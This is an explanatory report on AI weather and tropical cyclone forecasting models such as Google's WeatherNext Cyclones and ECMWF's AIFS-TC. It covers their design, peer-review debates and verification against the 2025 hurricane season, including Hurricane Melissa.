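The most relevant competing AI model is AIFS ENS, which ECMWF (2025) put into daily operation on 1 July 2025 with 51 forecasts per run. Alet and colleagues did not include it in their evaluation. Rasp and colleagues compared live forecasts from both models with observations from airport weather stations from 1 July to 11 August 2026. AIFS ENS, by then in its second version, performed about as well as WeatherNext 2 on temperature at 2 metres and slightly worse on wind at 10 metres.

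Six weeks in one season is a short test, and WeatherNext 2 was at a disadvantage. ECMWF had changed the system that produces the starting data in May 2026. The second version of AIFS ENS had trained on some data from the new system, and WeatherNext 2 had not. (Rasp and colleagues give the end of its training data as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, but both are before the change.)

The only comparison between WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS for the upper atmosphere is indirect. In those six weeks, WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better than AIFS ENS over the first week of the forecast, and in 2024 it was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2. These figures suggest that WeatherNext 2 is ahead of AIFS ENS by around 5%, but they come from different years and all come from Google. An independent comparison over a full year would be much stronger evidence.

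Outsiders can score WeatherNext 2 using WeatherBench 2, which lists it as FGN and has its forecasts for 2022. WeatherBench 2 has forecasts from two other AI ensembles, NeuralGCM and ArchesWeatherGen, only for 2020, so nobody can use it to compare them with WeatherNext 2 on the same weather. Google Research declines to name a best model, saying that no single measure suits every use.

Cheon's own model, Sonny-ENS, can be compared with the other models for 2022. It runs on a 1.5-degree grid, with points about 170 km apart at the equator, and took 2.7 days to train on one graphics chip, compared with about 1,960 TPU-days for WeatherNext 2. Over seven variables and lead times of one to ten days, its CRPS was 8.3% better than that of ENS and 2.2% better than that of the operational GenCast, but 6.3% worse than that of WeatherNext 2. The comparison favoured Sonny-ENS, because Cheon started it from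 ERA5 and also used ERA5 as the truth.

These figures are an outside check on Google's headline result. They imply that WeatherNext 2 was about 8% better than GenCast, close to the 6.5% that Google measured using a different year, a finer grid and different ground-truth data. They also show that, at coarse resolution, a model one person trained on a single server came within a few percent of WeatherNext 2.

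## How the cyclone version predicts track and strength

Tropical cyclones, hurricanes and typhoons are the same kind of storm, with names that vary by region. They form when warm seas make moist air rise, which leaves low pressure that draws in more air, and the Earth's rotation makes the system spin (Hunt 2026, *Ask a Scientist*). Forecasters need to predict a storm's track (its path) and its intensity (the strength of its winds). They used to rely on different models for each.

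WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both the track and the strength of a cyclone. Outside researchers often call it FNV3, the name used for its forecasts in Weather Lab. WeatherNext 2 has the same design, and Rasp and colleagues report that the two models give extremely similar results for storms.

### Coarse models for the path, fine models for the strength

Large-scale winds carry a cyclone along, so predicting its track requires a global model but little detail near the storm. Its strength depends on what happens within a few tens of kilometres of its centre. Forecasters therefore used global models, such as ENS with its 9 km grid, to predict tracks and regional models to predict strength. The leading US regional model, HAFS (Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System), has a 6 km grid with a 2 km grid inside it that follows the storm. This detail takes so much computing power that HAFS makes only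 one forecast at a time, and US forecasters use it only for the North Atlantic and East Pacific.

A referee asked why a model as detailed as HAFS was not also the best at predicting tracks. In the *Peer Review File*, Alet and colleagues give three reasons that they had discussed with hurricane forecasters. Where its grids meet, HAFS can lose part of the large-scale pattern that steers the storm. Its developers also tuned some of its simplified formulas mainly for strength, and a single forecast cannot reduce errors by averaging, as a group of forecasts can.

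A 28 km grid is too coarse for the core because a cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Suppose that a 10 km strip of a grid box lies in the ring, with winds of 120 knots, and the other 18 km has winds of 70 knots. The average across the box is about 88 knots, and the peak has disappeared. (One knot is 1.85 km/h.)

A network trained only on such data will predict storms that are too weak. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) measured this error in AIFS-Single, the single-forecast version of ECMWF's AI model, which has a similar grid. The maximum winds it predicted for the storms of 2025 were 28.8 knots too low on average. They blame both the grid and the blurring that comes from training a model to give a single answer.

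### Turning storm records into maps

Google trained the network on the measured strength of past storms as well as on the weather. The storm records come from IBTrACS, the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship, which combines data from forecasting agencies around the world. A "best track" is an agency's final estimate of a storm's position and strength, usually made after the storm with all the available observations. According to Google DeepMind, the archive supplied data on nearly 5,000 storms.

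US agencies average wind speed over one minute, while many others average it over ten, which gives lower values. Allen and colleagues convert ten-minute values to one-minute values by dividing by 0.88, so the same storm could have winds of 88 knots in one record and 100 in another. Alet and colleagues use the US values worldwide for consistency. They also trained the network on a second estimate of wind speed, made by converting other agencies' values to the US scale, but they do not evaluate it.

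IBTrACS is a table with a row for each storm at each time. The network works with maps, so Alet and colleagues converted each row into map layers on the same 0.25-degree grid as the weather data.

One layer represents whether a storm centre exists. Its value is 1 at each storm's centre and falls smoothly towards zero around it, forming a bump. If the network misplaces the centre, its bump will not line up with the real one, so the training score also penalises errors in position.

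The other layers contain the storm's properties, such as wind speed. Each layer has values only within 120 km of a recorded storm centre and is blank elsewhere. The value at a grid point is the one a storm would have if its centre were there. Training ignores the blank areas, so the network can learn how strong a storm would be separately from whether one exists.

This arrangement would be awkward in a diffusion model like GenCast, which receives a noisy version of the map it has to predict. The blank areas of that map would need a placeholder value, and the network could locate the storm from where the placeholder stopped. WeatherNext Cyclones never receives the target map, so it can't locate the storm this way.

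The 120 km radius is large enough for each circle to cover about 60 grid points, which gives the network enough to learn from, and small enough that two circles would overlap only if their centres were less than 240 km apart. Alet and colleagues say that no two storms in the historical record came that close. They also based the size partly on the circles that forecasting centres use to check storm probabilities. A referee asked them to test other sizes, but they replied that each would need expensive retraining, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the radius.

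Twelve of the layers describe the storm's size using wind radii. A wind radius is the distance from the centre to which winds of a given strength extend. The records use three thresholds: 34 knots (tropical-storm force), 50 knots and 64 knots (hurricane force). Each threshold has a separate radius for the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west quadrants, because cyclones are often lopsided. If the 34-knot winds reach 200 km to the north-east but only 110 km to the south-west, they will cover a town 150 km north-east of the centre but not one 150 km south-west of it.

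Many wind radii are missing from the archive, but some can be inferred from the storm's maximum wind. A storm with a maximum wind of 54 knots has no 64-knot winds, so all four of its 64-knot radii must be zero. Alet and colleagues filled in such values before training.

The remaining layers give the maximum wind speed, the minimum central pressure and the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. With the existence layer, the total is 16, not counting the second estimate of wind speed. The distance to the strongest winds is the least reliable. A referee pointed out that US forecasters didn't start checking it after each Atlantic season until 2021, so most of the training values are doubtful. Alet and colleagues left this distance out of their published evaluation.

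### Training on storms and weather together

Alet and colleagues first train the network on ordinary weather. They then train only the part that produces the cyclone layers, for 5,000 updates, while the rest stays fixed. After that, they train the whole network on weather and cyclones together, for 20,000 updates on ERA5 and then in the usual final stage on HRES-fc0.

Storms cover so little of the globe that the network could predict them badly and still score well. To prevent this, Alet and colleagues give the layers for storm existence, wind speed and pressure a weight of 10 in the training score, compared with 0.5 for geopotential.

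### From maps to tracks

Each pass of the network predicts the cyclone layers along with the weather. A separate program, the tracker, turns these layers into storm tracks. It starts from the known position of each storm and searches the existence layer for the centre at the next step. It rejects candidates with a value below 0.3, a threshold that Alet and colleagues chose by judgement rather than by testing alternatives. The tracker repeats the search at every step and joins the centres into a path. It can start a new track if a storm forms during the forecast. Each ensemble member has its own set of tracks.

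The tracker estimates the storm's properties at its centre by interpolating between the surrounding grid points. If the centre is halfway between two points with winds of 90 and 94 knots, the estimate is 92 knots. Centres can therefore lie between grid points, which matters because the nearest point can be almost 20 km away.

The first version of the tracker, which Google used until September 2025, averaged the values over the area around the centre. This smoothed out the wind radii, which depend on exactly where the centre is. Switching to interpolation greatly improved forecasts of storm size without any change to the network.

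### Adjusting a forecast to the latest observations

Forecasters have to issue their guidance before the model's newest run is ready. At 12:00, for example, they may have to use the forecast that started from the 06:00 analysis, even though they already have a newer estimate of the storm's position and strength. For live forecasts, these estimates come from TCVitals, the real-time storm reports of US forecasting agencies, according to Google's guide to Weather Lab.

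Alet and colleagues use the new estimate to correct the older forecast. Suppose the 06:00 run predicted winds of 75 knots at 12:00, but observers estimate 85 knots and place the storm's centre 40 km further north than predicted. A simple correction would move the rest of the track 40 km north and add 10 knots to the later wind speeds, so that the forecast begins from the storm's observed state.

They first called this "earlification" because it turns a late forecast into one available early. A referee could not find the term in earlier cyclone research, so they changed it to "interpolation", the usual name for the practice, which the US National Hurricane Center already applied to other models.

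The correction changes the finished storm forecast but not the weather maps, so it is not data assimilation, as another referee stressed. If the 06:00 run put the storm too far south because its steering winds were wrong, the correction does not fix those winds.

### Storm values never feed back into the weather

The same referee had a more basic objection. The network predicts a storm's strength from the weather, but this prediction has no effect on the weather that follows. Adding the cyclone layers, C, to the formula for a rollout of weather maps, X, gives:

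$$p(X^{1:T},C^{1:T}\mid X^{0},X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^{t},C^{t}\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2})$$

Each step produces both X and C, but only earlier values of X appear as inputs.

Suppose on the third day the cyclone layers contain a 130-knot storm, but the same storm reaches only 70 knots in the coarse weather maps. The next step starts from the weaker storm. A real 130-knot storm would stir up more cold water from below and change the winds around it, but the 130-knot value cannot produce these effects in the forecast.

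The referee concluded that the model was a global weather forecast with "a cyclone-aware diagnostic/downscaling module" attached, and that it did not simulate the storm's core. Alet and colleagues accepted that the influence runs only one way and changed their wording to say that the model infers a storm's strength rather than resolving or simulating it.

The network does not receive its own previous estimate, so a storm's predicted strength could jump unrealistically between steps. Alet and colleagues chose this design because live storm reports have different errors from the archive, and a network trained to rely on one might do badly with the other. They cannot rule out small inconsistencies, but they did not find the many false alarms of rapid intensification (a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours) that frequent jumps would produce.

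### Is joint training necessary?

The referee asked why Google had not trained a weather model first and a separate model for storm strength afterwards, if storm values do not affect the weather. Alet and colleagues replied that fewer than 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone, so the network benefits from what it has learned from terabytes of ordinary weather data. They added that learning about storms can improve the network's weather maps, and that one model is easier to maintain than two.

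Two experiments on 2023 storms tested the benefits of training on storm records and of predicting storms directly. The first compared networks trained with and without the records, using TempestExtremes to find storms in both networks' weather maps. Training on the records made track predictions slightly more accurate between about five and seven days ahead but made almost no difference to strength predictions. The second used only the network trained on storm records, and compared the direct predictions from its cyclone layers with the storms TempestExtremes found in its weather maps. The direct predictions were consistently better on strength.

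The large improvement in strength forecasts therefore came from predicting strength directly. Alet and colleagues did not test the referee's alternative, a separate network trained to estimate storm strength from finished weather maps, so the experiments do not show that the weather model itself has to make this prediction.

### ECMWF's correction after the forecast

Allen and colleagues, at Cambridge and ECMWF, built a system close to that alternative, called AIFS-TC. It leaves the weather model unchanged and learns to correct the model's errors in storm strength.

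AIFS-TC combines a finished AIFS-Single forecast, including the wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential around the storm, with recent estimates of the storm's actual position and strength. Two kinds of model each estimate a correction to the forecast. One uses decision trees, which combine many simple rules based on 112 measurements. The other is a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, which takes maps centred on the storm as input. The final correction gives the trees' estimate a weight of 0.6 and the network's 0.4. If AIFS-Single predicts 60 knots and the trees and network give corrections of 50 and 45 knots, the result is 60 + 30 + 18, or 108 knots.

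Allen and colleagues trained AIFS-TC on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 70 storms from 2025. The average error in maximum wind fell from 28.9 knots to 10.8. WeatherNext Cyclones had an average error of 10.2 knots, and the difference between the two systems is small enough to be due to chance. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and built AIFS-TC in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

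This result weakens the argument for joint training. AIFS-TC learned from only nine years of storms, far fewer than Google used, and still predicted strength about as well as WeatherNext Cyclones. But the two models differ in more than their training approach, because AIFS-TC receives the storm's recent strength as an input and the network in WeatherNext Cyclones does not. This may be why AIFS-TC did slightly better at short lead times and WeatherNext Cyclones at long ones, although those differences could be due to chance.

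AIFS-TC also predicts less, giving a single estimate of wind and pressure without wind radii or probabilities, and it takes its track from AIFS-Single. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, say that ECMWF is working on a real-time version and plans to extend the method to its AI ensemble. In a prototype they show for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, the corrected forecasts followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak.

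### Why coarse data work so well

Nobody has fully explained how WeatherNext Cyclones predicts strength so accurately from coarse data. Each of its grid boxes covers almost 200 times the area of a box in HAFS's inner grid. Google DeepMind says the results surprised scientists and calls the explanation an open research question.

WeatherNext 2-mini's skill at predicting cyclones is even harder to explain, because its grid points are 111 km apart. A circle with a radius of 120 km contains only about four of them, and a storm's whole core can fit between neighbouring points. Alet and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model under the name WeatherNext Cyclones Mini. It was less accurate than the full version but mostly better than GenCast, ENS and HAFS on track, strength and size.

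Part of the advantage over HAFS comes from comparing an ensemble average with HAFS's single forecast. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that averaging systematically reduces errors. The tests of the mini version also used forecasts corrected to the storm's latest observed strength, which helps most at short lead times.

A storm's strength depends heavily on its surroundings, which probably explains much of the rest. Warm water and moist air strengthen a cyclone, while winds that change sharply with height can break it up, and a coarse grid can show all of these. The central pressure in the weather maps also helps in estimating the maximum wind. Alet and colleagues considerably improved GenCast's estimates of storm strength just by calculating the wind from the pressure. The network could learn such relationships from past storms without representing the ring of strongest winds.

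AIFS-TC supports this explanation because it also recovers realistic storm strengths from a coarse forecast. *FAST-ML* (2026), which combines physics with machine learning, offers weaker support. Using coarse weather data, it matched or beat WeatherNext Cyclones at predicting strength, but only in selected Atlantic storms, and one version used storm tracks from Google's model.

None of this work identifies which features of the weather maps the networks rely on, or how coarse the data could become before the forecasts failed. Missing detail should matter most in rapid intensification, because small-scale processes in the storm's core can trigger it. Allen and colleagues found that in cases of rapid intensification in 2025, WeatherNext Cyclones underestimated maximum winds by an average of 23 knots and AIFS-TC by 19.5. But official US forecasts were also 19.7 knots too low, even though the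 forecasters could consult fine-grid models, so coarse data cannot be the only reason for the errors.

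## How the cyclone forecasts performed in tests and in live seasons

In tests on past storms and in most of a live season, Google's AI predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the leading physics-based models. Its forecasts of storm strength were also among the best, although the US regional model HAFS did better at some lead times. Alet and colleagues first tested FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, using a separate program to find storms in weather maps. Their later tests and the 2025 live forecasts used WeatherNext Cyclones, which predicts storms directly.

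### FGN with a separate storm tracker

In their 2025 paper, Alet and colleagues ran the TempestExtremes program on forecasts from FGN and GenCast. They matched a predicted storm to a named cyclone in the IBTrACS archive if the two started within 100 km of each other. They then averaged the storm's position across each ensemble's members and measured the distance from that average to the recorded centre.

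FGN had an advantage of about 24 hours over GenCast at lead times from three to five and a half days. For example, its cyclone forecasts for three days ahead were roughly as accurate as GenCast's for two days ahead.

Part of this advantage comes from FGN's six-hour steps, because GenCast produces a map only every 12 hours. A storm moving at 25 km/h travels 150 km between FGN's maps and 300 km between GenCast's, so the tracker is more likely to lose it or jump to another storm when using GenCast. The researchers also tested a version of FGN with 12-hour steps. It was less accurate than the six-hour version, but it still beat GenCast beyond two days, and its lead grew with time. They concluded that most of the improvement comes from better weather forecasts. They did not quantify how much each factor contributed, and the shorter step may explain most of the gain in the first two days.

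The researchers also tested the probability of a cyclone strike in each one-degree cell of the map, which they calculated as the share of ensemble members with a storm centre there. Up to five days ahead, FGN's probabilities had a higher relative economic value than GenCast's for almost every ratio of the cost of preparing to the loss avoided. FGN's lead was largest for users whose cost of preparing was low compared with their potential loss.

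### WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 to 2025

In the larger test, published in *Nature* in August 2026, Alet and colleagues evaluated WeatherNext Cyclones. They chose its design using storms from 2022, then retrained it for each test year on data through the end of the previous year, so the test storms were never in its training data. The tests for 2023 and 2024 cover the whole world, and those for 2025 cover the North Atlantic and East Pacific.

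The researchers compared the cyclone forecasts mainly with those from ENS and GenCast for track and from HAFS for strength. They corrected each forecast to the latest observations, as forecasters do, but reduced the correction steadily to zero over 48 hours, so it does not affect the five-day results. If a forecast starts 40 km too far south, for example, the correction is 40 km at first, 20 km a day later and zero from 48 hours onwards.

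| Model | Average track error five days ahead | Lead time at which the error reaches 230 km |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km | 5 days |
| GenCast | 335 km | About 4 days |
| ENS | 370 km | About 3.75 days |

WeatherNext Cyclones had an error 38% smaller than that of ENS. The comparison slightly favored ENS, because Alet and colleagues scored it as if it reached forecasters six hours after its starting time, when it normally takes about 12 (as they explain in the paper's supplement). About three-quarters of the storms came after ECMWF refined the ENS grid in June 2023, so the result does not depend on comparison with an outdated version of ENS.

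WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day forecasts had average errors of around 100 km in position and 11 knots in maximum wind, according to charts from Google DeepMind.

### What an extra day means

A model's lead-time advantage is how much further ahead it can forecast than another model with the same average error. The average error reaches 230 km at about 3.75 days for ENS and at five days for WeatherNext Cyclones, which gives WeatherNext Cyclones an advantage of about 30 hours. Its advantage over GenCast is about 24 hours.

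The tests measured forecast accuracy, not when anyone issued a warning, although Google DeepMind describes the gain as "an extra day of warning". The US National Hurricane Center issues a tropical-storm watch about 48 hours before it expects damaging winds and a warning about 36 hours before (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). With better track forecasts, the centre could warn people earlier, or keep the same schedule and warn a shorter stretch of coast, but neither change happens automatically when a model improves.

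Most of the gain probably comes from better forecasts of the winds that steer storms. For ordinary weather variables five days ahead, WeatherNext Cyclones has an average advantage of 16 hours over GenCast and 27 hours over ENS. Training on storm records adds about six hours to the track advantage at long lead times.

The 16-hour advantage is about twice what the rule of thumb from Rasp and colleagues would give. They equate a 5% improvement with six hours, whereas Alet and colleagues measured the advantage separately for each variable and level. Some quantities high in the atmosphere gained 48 hours or more, which raises the average.

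### How Google calculated a decade of progress

Google DeepMind also equates the improvement with a decade of meteorological progress. To make this comparison, Alet and colleagues measured how much two physics-based models had improved over ten years and compared that with the new model's lead over each. For forecasts of cyclone strength, they used HWRF, an older US regional model with a long enough record.

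| | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | ENS | HWRF |
| Periods compared | 2005–2014 and 2015–2024 | 2009–2014 and 2019–2024 |
| Error at which they measured lead time | 300 km | 15 knots |
| Lead time the model gained between the periods | 22 hours | 31 hours |
| Lead of WeatherNext Cyclones over the model in 2023–2024 | 27 hours | 40 hours |

At the rate ENS improved, 27 hours is worth about 12 years. The same calculation for strength gives about 13. (The track figure is 27 hours here and 30 in the main test because the researchers used a different error level and left out the correction to the latest observations.)

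The calculation is sound for track, because it compares ensemble averages throughout, but it overstates the model's gain in forecasting strength. HWRF made single forecasts in both periods, so its 31-hour gain came entirely from better forecasting, whereas part of the model's 40-hour gain comes from comparing an ensemble average with a single forecast.

The phrase "a decade of progress" also refers only to how well two models predict cyclones. That progress is not due to WeatherNext Cyclones alone, because the ECMWF analyses it relies on improved over the same years.

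### Strength, size and rapid intensification

Three days ahead, WeatherNext Cyclones' average error in maximum wind was 3.75 knots lower than that of HAFS. Its average error was lower at every lead time, but the difference was statistically significant only from half a day to three and a quarter days. Alet and colleagues mapped the errors by location and found that WeatherNext Cyclones rarely did much worse than ENS, but that HAFS more often predicted storm strength better than it did.

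WeatherNext Cyclones beat the other ensembles by a much wider margin. Its CRPS for maximum wind was less than half that of ENS and GenCast at many lead times. HAFS, which specialises in storm strength, is harder to beat. WeatherNext Cyclones was also more accurate than ENS and HAFS at predicting how far 34-knot winds would extend.

Rapid intensification is especially dangerous because it leaves people little time to react. The researchers scored these forecasts with the critical success index:

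$$\mathrm{CSI}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

Alet and colleagues report that WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5 on an index of how well models predict rapid intensification, compared with just below 0.3 for the leading operational models. The index is the number of correct predictions divided by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. For example, a model that predicts 14 of 20 cases, misses 6 and gives 8 false alarms scores 14/28, or 0.5. The test covered the first 24 hours of each forecast in the Atlantic and East Pacific.

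This comparison also favours an ensemble. HAFS gives a yes-or-no forecast of rapid intensification, so it has a single score. An ensemble gives a probability, and the researchers tried a range of cut-offs for converting it to a yes or no. The 0.5 appears to be the best score from those cut-offs, but a forecaster would have to choose one before the season. The probabilities were generally well calibrated.

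A *Nature* referee wrote in the *Peer Review File* that they had independently evaluated Google's live forecasts and found them better than existing models on rapid intensification and on the probabilities for storm strength. The referee is anonymous and gave no figures, so this is weaker evidence than a published test.

### What the scoring leaves out

The main comparisons count a forecast only if every model predicted that the storm would still exist at that time. This prevents a model from improving its average by skipping difficult cases that other models forecast, but it also means that a model isn't penalized for missing a storm entirely. If one model predicts ten storms and another predicts only the six easiest, the comparison uses those six and ignores the second model's four misses.

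A referee raised this problem and asked for each model's hit rate. In the published tests, an ensemble's average track is scored even if the storm has disappeared from up to 70% of the ensemble's members. Alet and colleagues partly address the problem with their tests of wind and track probabilities, which use every forecast and include storms that the model missed.

Those tests also include storms that form during the forecast, but they do not separately measure how well the model predicts formation. The referee had asked for a direct test, such as the error in where and when each storm formed, but the paper does not include one. It describes how the tracker starts tracking a new storm and discards any that lasts two and a half days or less, which limits false alarms but could remove some real, short-lived storms.

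The same referee noted that the paper advertised forecasts of up to 15 days but offered little evidence beyond five. The final version includes tests of wind probabilities at seven and ten days, but no cyclone results near day 15. The number of cases also falls quickly with lead time, from 1,157 forecasts at one day to 407 at five days and 211 at seven in the comparison with GenCast on strength. Several forecasts often come from the same storm, so there are even fewer independent cases.

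Outside the Atlantic and East Pacific, the results for strength depend heavily on whose wind estimates are correct. Alet and colleagues used US estimates everywhere to train and score the model. A good score in the Indian Ocean therefore means that the forecasts matched the US estimates, but the local agency may have recorded a different strength. The referee also asked whether the model might wrongly carry over patterns from the well-observed Atlantic to basins with poorer data. Consistent scores across basins cannot answer this, because the same estimates were used for both training and scoring.

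### Adding the model to the forecasters' average

Hurricane forecasters usually combine several models into an average called a consensus, because the models' errors partly cancel out. The National Hurricane Center has one for track, called TVCN, and one for strength, called IVCN. Alet and colleagues calculated how adding WeatherNext Cyclones to each would have affected forecasts for the storms in their test.

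Based on storms from 2022, the new model received a weight of 75% for latitude, 89% for longitude and 42% for maximum wind in the combined forecast. If the model predicted winds of 100 knots and IVCN, which has the other 58% of the wind weight, predicted 120, the combined forecast would be 111.6 knots.

The new model reduced the track consensus's error by 28% on average, and by between 18% and 38% depending on lead time. For strength, the average reduction was only 6%. WeatherNext Cyclones alone predicted strength better than IVCN at short lead times but worse at long ones.

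A new model helps a consensus most when it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. The physics-based models' errors were often more correlated with one another than with those of WeatherNext Cyclones. Alet and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still add substantial value in predicting a cyclone's strength, but the weights suggest they add much less in predicting its track.

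### The 2025 hurricane season

The National Hurricane Center, which forecasts storms in the Atlantic and East Pacific, first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Its forecasters saw the average of Google's ensemble, corrected to the latest observations, under the label GDMI. According to Hugging Face, GDMI was the centre's processed version of WeatherNext Cyclones. WeatherNext 2 went into operation only in October.

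After each season, the centre compares its official forecasts, and the models behind them, with the final record of every storm. Cangialosi and colleagues published the results for 2025 in March 2026:

| Basin | Google's model on track | Google's model on strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but not at 96 or 120 | About level with the official forecast at most lead times, and behind it at 12 and 96 hours |
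| East Pacific | Better than the official forecast and every consensus from 48 to 120 hours | Best single model from 12 to 48 hours, and behind HAFS from 60 to 120 |

The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the East Pacific, because Google's forecasts were not yet available.

In the Atlantic, the average track error of the official forecasts was 37 km at 12 hours, 99 km at 48 hours and 300 km at 120 hours. In the East Pacific, it was only 185 km at 120 hours, and the centre set accuracy records from 24 hours onwards. Track errors vary so much by basin and season that the 230 km from the *Nature* test is not a reliable guide to any one year.

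The centre therefore also calculates skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms. The official Atlantic forecast had a skill of 72% at 48 hours, which implies a baseline error of about 350 km. Google's model had slightly higher skill.

Storm strength was much harder to predict in the Atlantic that year. Three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest category, and there were 23 episodes of rapid intensification. The official 48-hour forecast of maximum wind was off by 13.7 knots on average, against a target of 10. Google's model performed about as well at that lead time, so its error was probably similar.

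In the *Nature* paper's tests, WeatherNext Cyclones had a lower average error than HAFS for storm strength at every lead time, but the difference was not statistically significant beyond about three days. In the live East Pacific season, HAFS predicted strength better from 60 hours onwards. One season in one basin is a small sample, but together the two results give little reason to prefer Google's model to HAFS for strength at four or five days.

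Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported a preliminary analysis by James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre, in which Google's model came first for both track and strength in both basins. The final figures support the track result among single models, but not the strength result at longer lead times in the East Pacific.

Like Google's model, ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the two basins, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), but it had essentially no skill at predicting strength. Google's model differed from the other AI models by combining accurate track forecasts with useful strength forecasts.

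The forecasters could see Google's predictions when they made the official forecast, so some of its accuracy may have come from the model it was later compared with. The comparison is also not fully independent of Google, because John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who worked on the verification report, co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Franklin. But the centre applied its usual rules, and its report includes several results that favour other models.

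The forecasters' live record may slightly understate how well the model could forecast by the end of the year, because it mixes two versions of the tracker. Alet and colleagues report that the version Google introduced on 25 September 2025 noticeably improved strength forecasts.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica at Category 5 on 28 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center had issued its first advisory on the storm on 21 October. About five days before landfall, it predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly to Category 4. On 24 October, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the centre predicted that it would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane four days later. According to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, the track error of that forecast was 11 nautical miles (about 20 km).

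That was exceptional even for a good season. In 2025, the centre's average Atlantic error was 37 km for forecasts only 12 hours ahead. A single four-day forecast that accurate is partly luck, so the average error over the whole storm is better evidence. The official five-day forecasts for Melissa had about half the average error of those from the previous five years.

Google DeepMind writes that its model helped the centre make "a historic forecast" by predicting the rapid intensification and the landfall in Jamaica. The centre's scores partly support this. Google's model forecast Melissa's track best, with accuracy at least equal to the official forecast's and considerably better than any other single model's. The official forecast also beat nearly all the models, so the forecasters chose well which guidance to trust.

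The scores cannot show how much the forecasters relied on Google's model, or what they would have predicted without it. The forecasters were responsible for the official track and strength forecasts and for the warnings. They decided in real time to trust a new type of model that had not yet completed a single season.

Rapid intensification is still hard to forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues list it among the centre's biggest challenges, and they report large errors for Hurricane Humberto while it was strengthening. They also report that predicted winds were too weak on average at four and five days. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, a CNN report by Freedman, describes forecasters as saying that the model let them reach the "holy grail" of accurately predicting rapid changes in strength. Melissa is a good example of such a prediction, but the season as a whole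 does not support that claim.

### A thousand members and the 2026 season

For the 2026 season, Google increased the live cyclone ensemble from 50 members to 1,000, mainly to estimate small probabilities. The lowest probability above zero was 2% with 50 members (one member in 50) and is 0.1% with 1,000.

Forecasters can turn the ensemble members into a map of wind risk. Each member has its own track and wind radii, so the software can count how many members bring winds above a threshold to each place. The counts are approximate, because four wind radii give only a rough outline of a storm and winds do not weaken evenly with distance from the centre.

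Alet and colleagues tested these probabilities on storms from 2023 and 2024, using relative economic value. Even with 50 members, WeatherNext Cyclones was more valuable than ENS at every cost-to-loss ratio they examined. The extra members helped most at longer lead times and for users with very low ratios. For example, a company that can spend £1,000 to prevent a £1 million loss has a ratio of 0.001, so it should act on a 0.1% chance of that loss. A 50-member ensemble is too small to distinguish that chance from zero. For such a user, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

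The gain could be smaller in practice. The researchers calculated the value for each user at whichever probability threshold worked best, which real users do not know beforehand, rather than fixing the threshold in advance at the ratio of cost to loss. Users with higher ratios also gain less from the extra members, because 50 members are already enough to estimate a chance of 20% or 30% reasonably well.

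These results come from past storms, so they do not show whether the larger ensemble improved the centre's forecasts in 2026. The centre published its full verification of the 2025 season four months after the season ended. On the same schedule, comparable figures for 2026 would appear in spring 2027.

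## Errors in extreme winds, ensemble spread and rainfall

WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a storm's strength separately from the weather, but anyone using the ordinary WeatherNext 2 maps has to rely on the winds they show. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) at the French computing institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, found that WeatherNext 2's maps placed tropical cyclones much better than ENS did but underestimated their strongest winds.

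### Fifty-three storms from 2025

The test covers 53 storms from 2025 that reached hurricane strength (64 knots). For each storm, Chalumeau and colleagues took one 15-day forecast from Google's public archive and compared it with forecasts from the operational GenCast and from ENS, which by then had its finer 9 km grid. The forecasts start at least 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed, so the models had to predict how the storm would grow as well as where it would move. Each ensemble has 49 members because some files were missing from the GenCast and ENS archives.

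The researchers located the storms in the maps with TempestExtremes. They did not score the average of the members' positions, because an average can hide important differences. In forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi, for example, the ENS members split into separate clusters. The researchers instead turned the members' positions into a smooth map of probability for each lead time and looked up its value at the storm's real position. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

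$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\log \hat{p}_t(y_t)$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of lead times, p̂ₜ is the probability map at lead time t, and yₜ is the real position. Lower scores are better. Because the score is a logarithm, a model that scores 0.69 lower than another typically assigned twice as much probability to the real position.

| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
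| Average track score (41 storms) | 12.13 | 12.55 | 13.06 |
| Storms on which the model scored best | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| Members that contained the storm (53 storms) | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Peak wind compared with HRES-fc0 | Too weak | Too weak | Within 10% |
| Spread of winds around the storm | Too narrow | Too narrow | Too wide |

WeatherNext 2 typically assigned about 2.5 times as much probability as ENS to a storm's actual position, and it scored better than ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms. It scored better than GenCast on 25 storms (61%). Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this test alone is weak evidence that WeatherNext 2 tracks storms better than GenCast.

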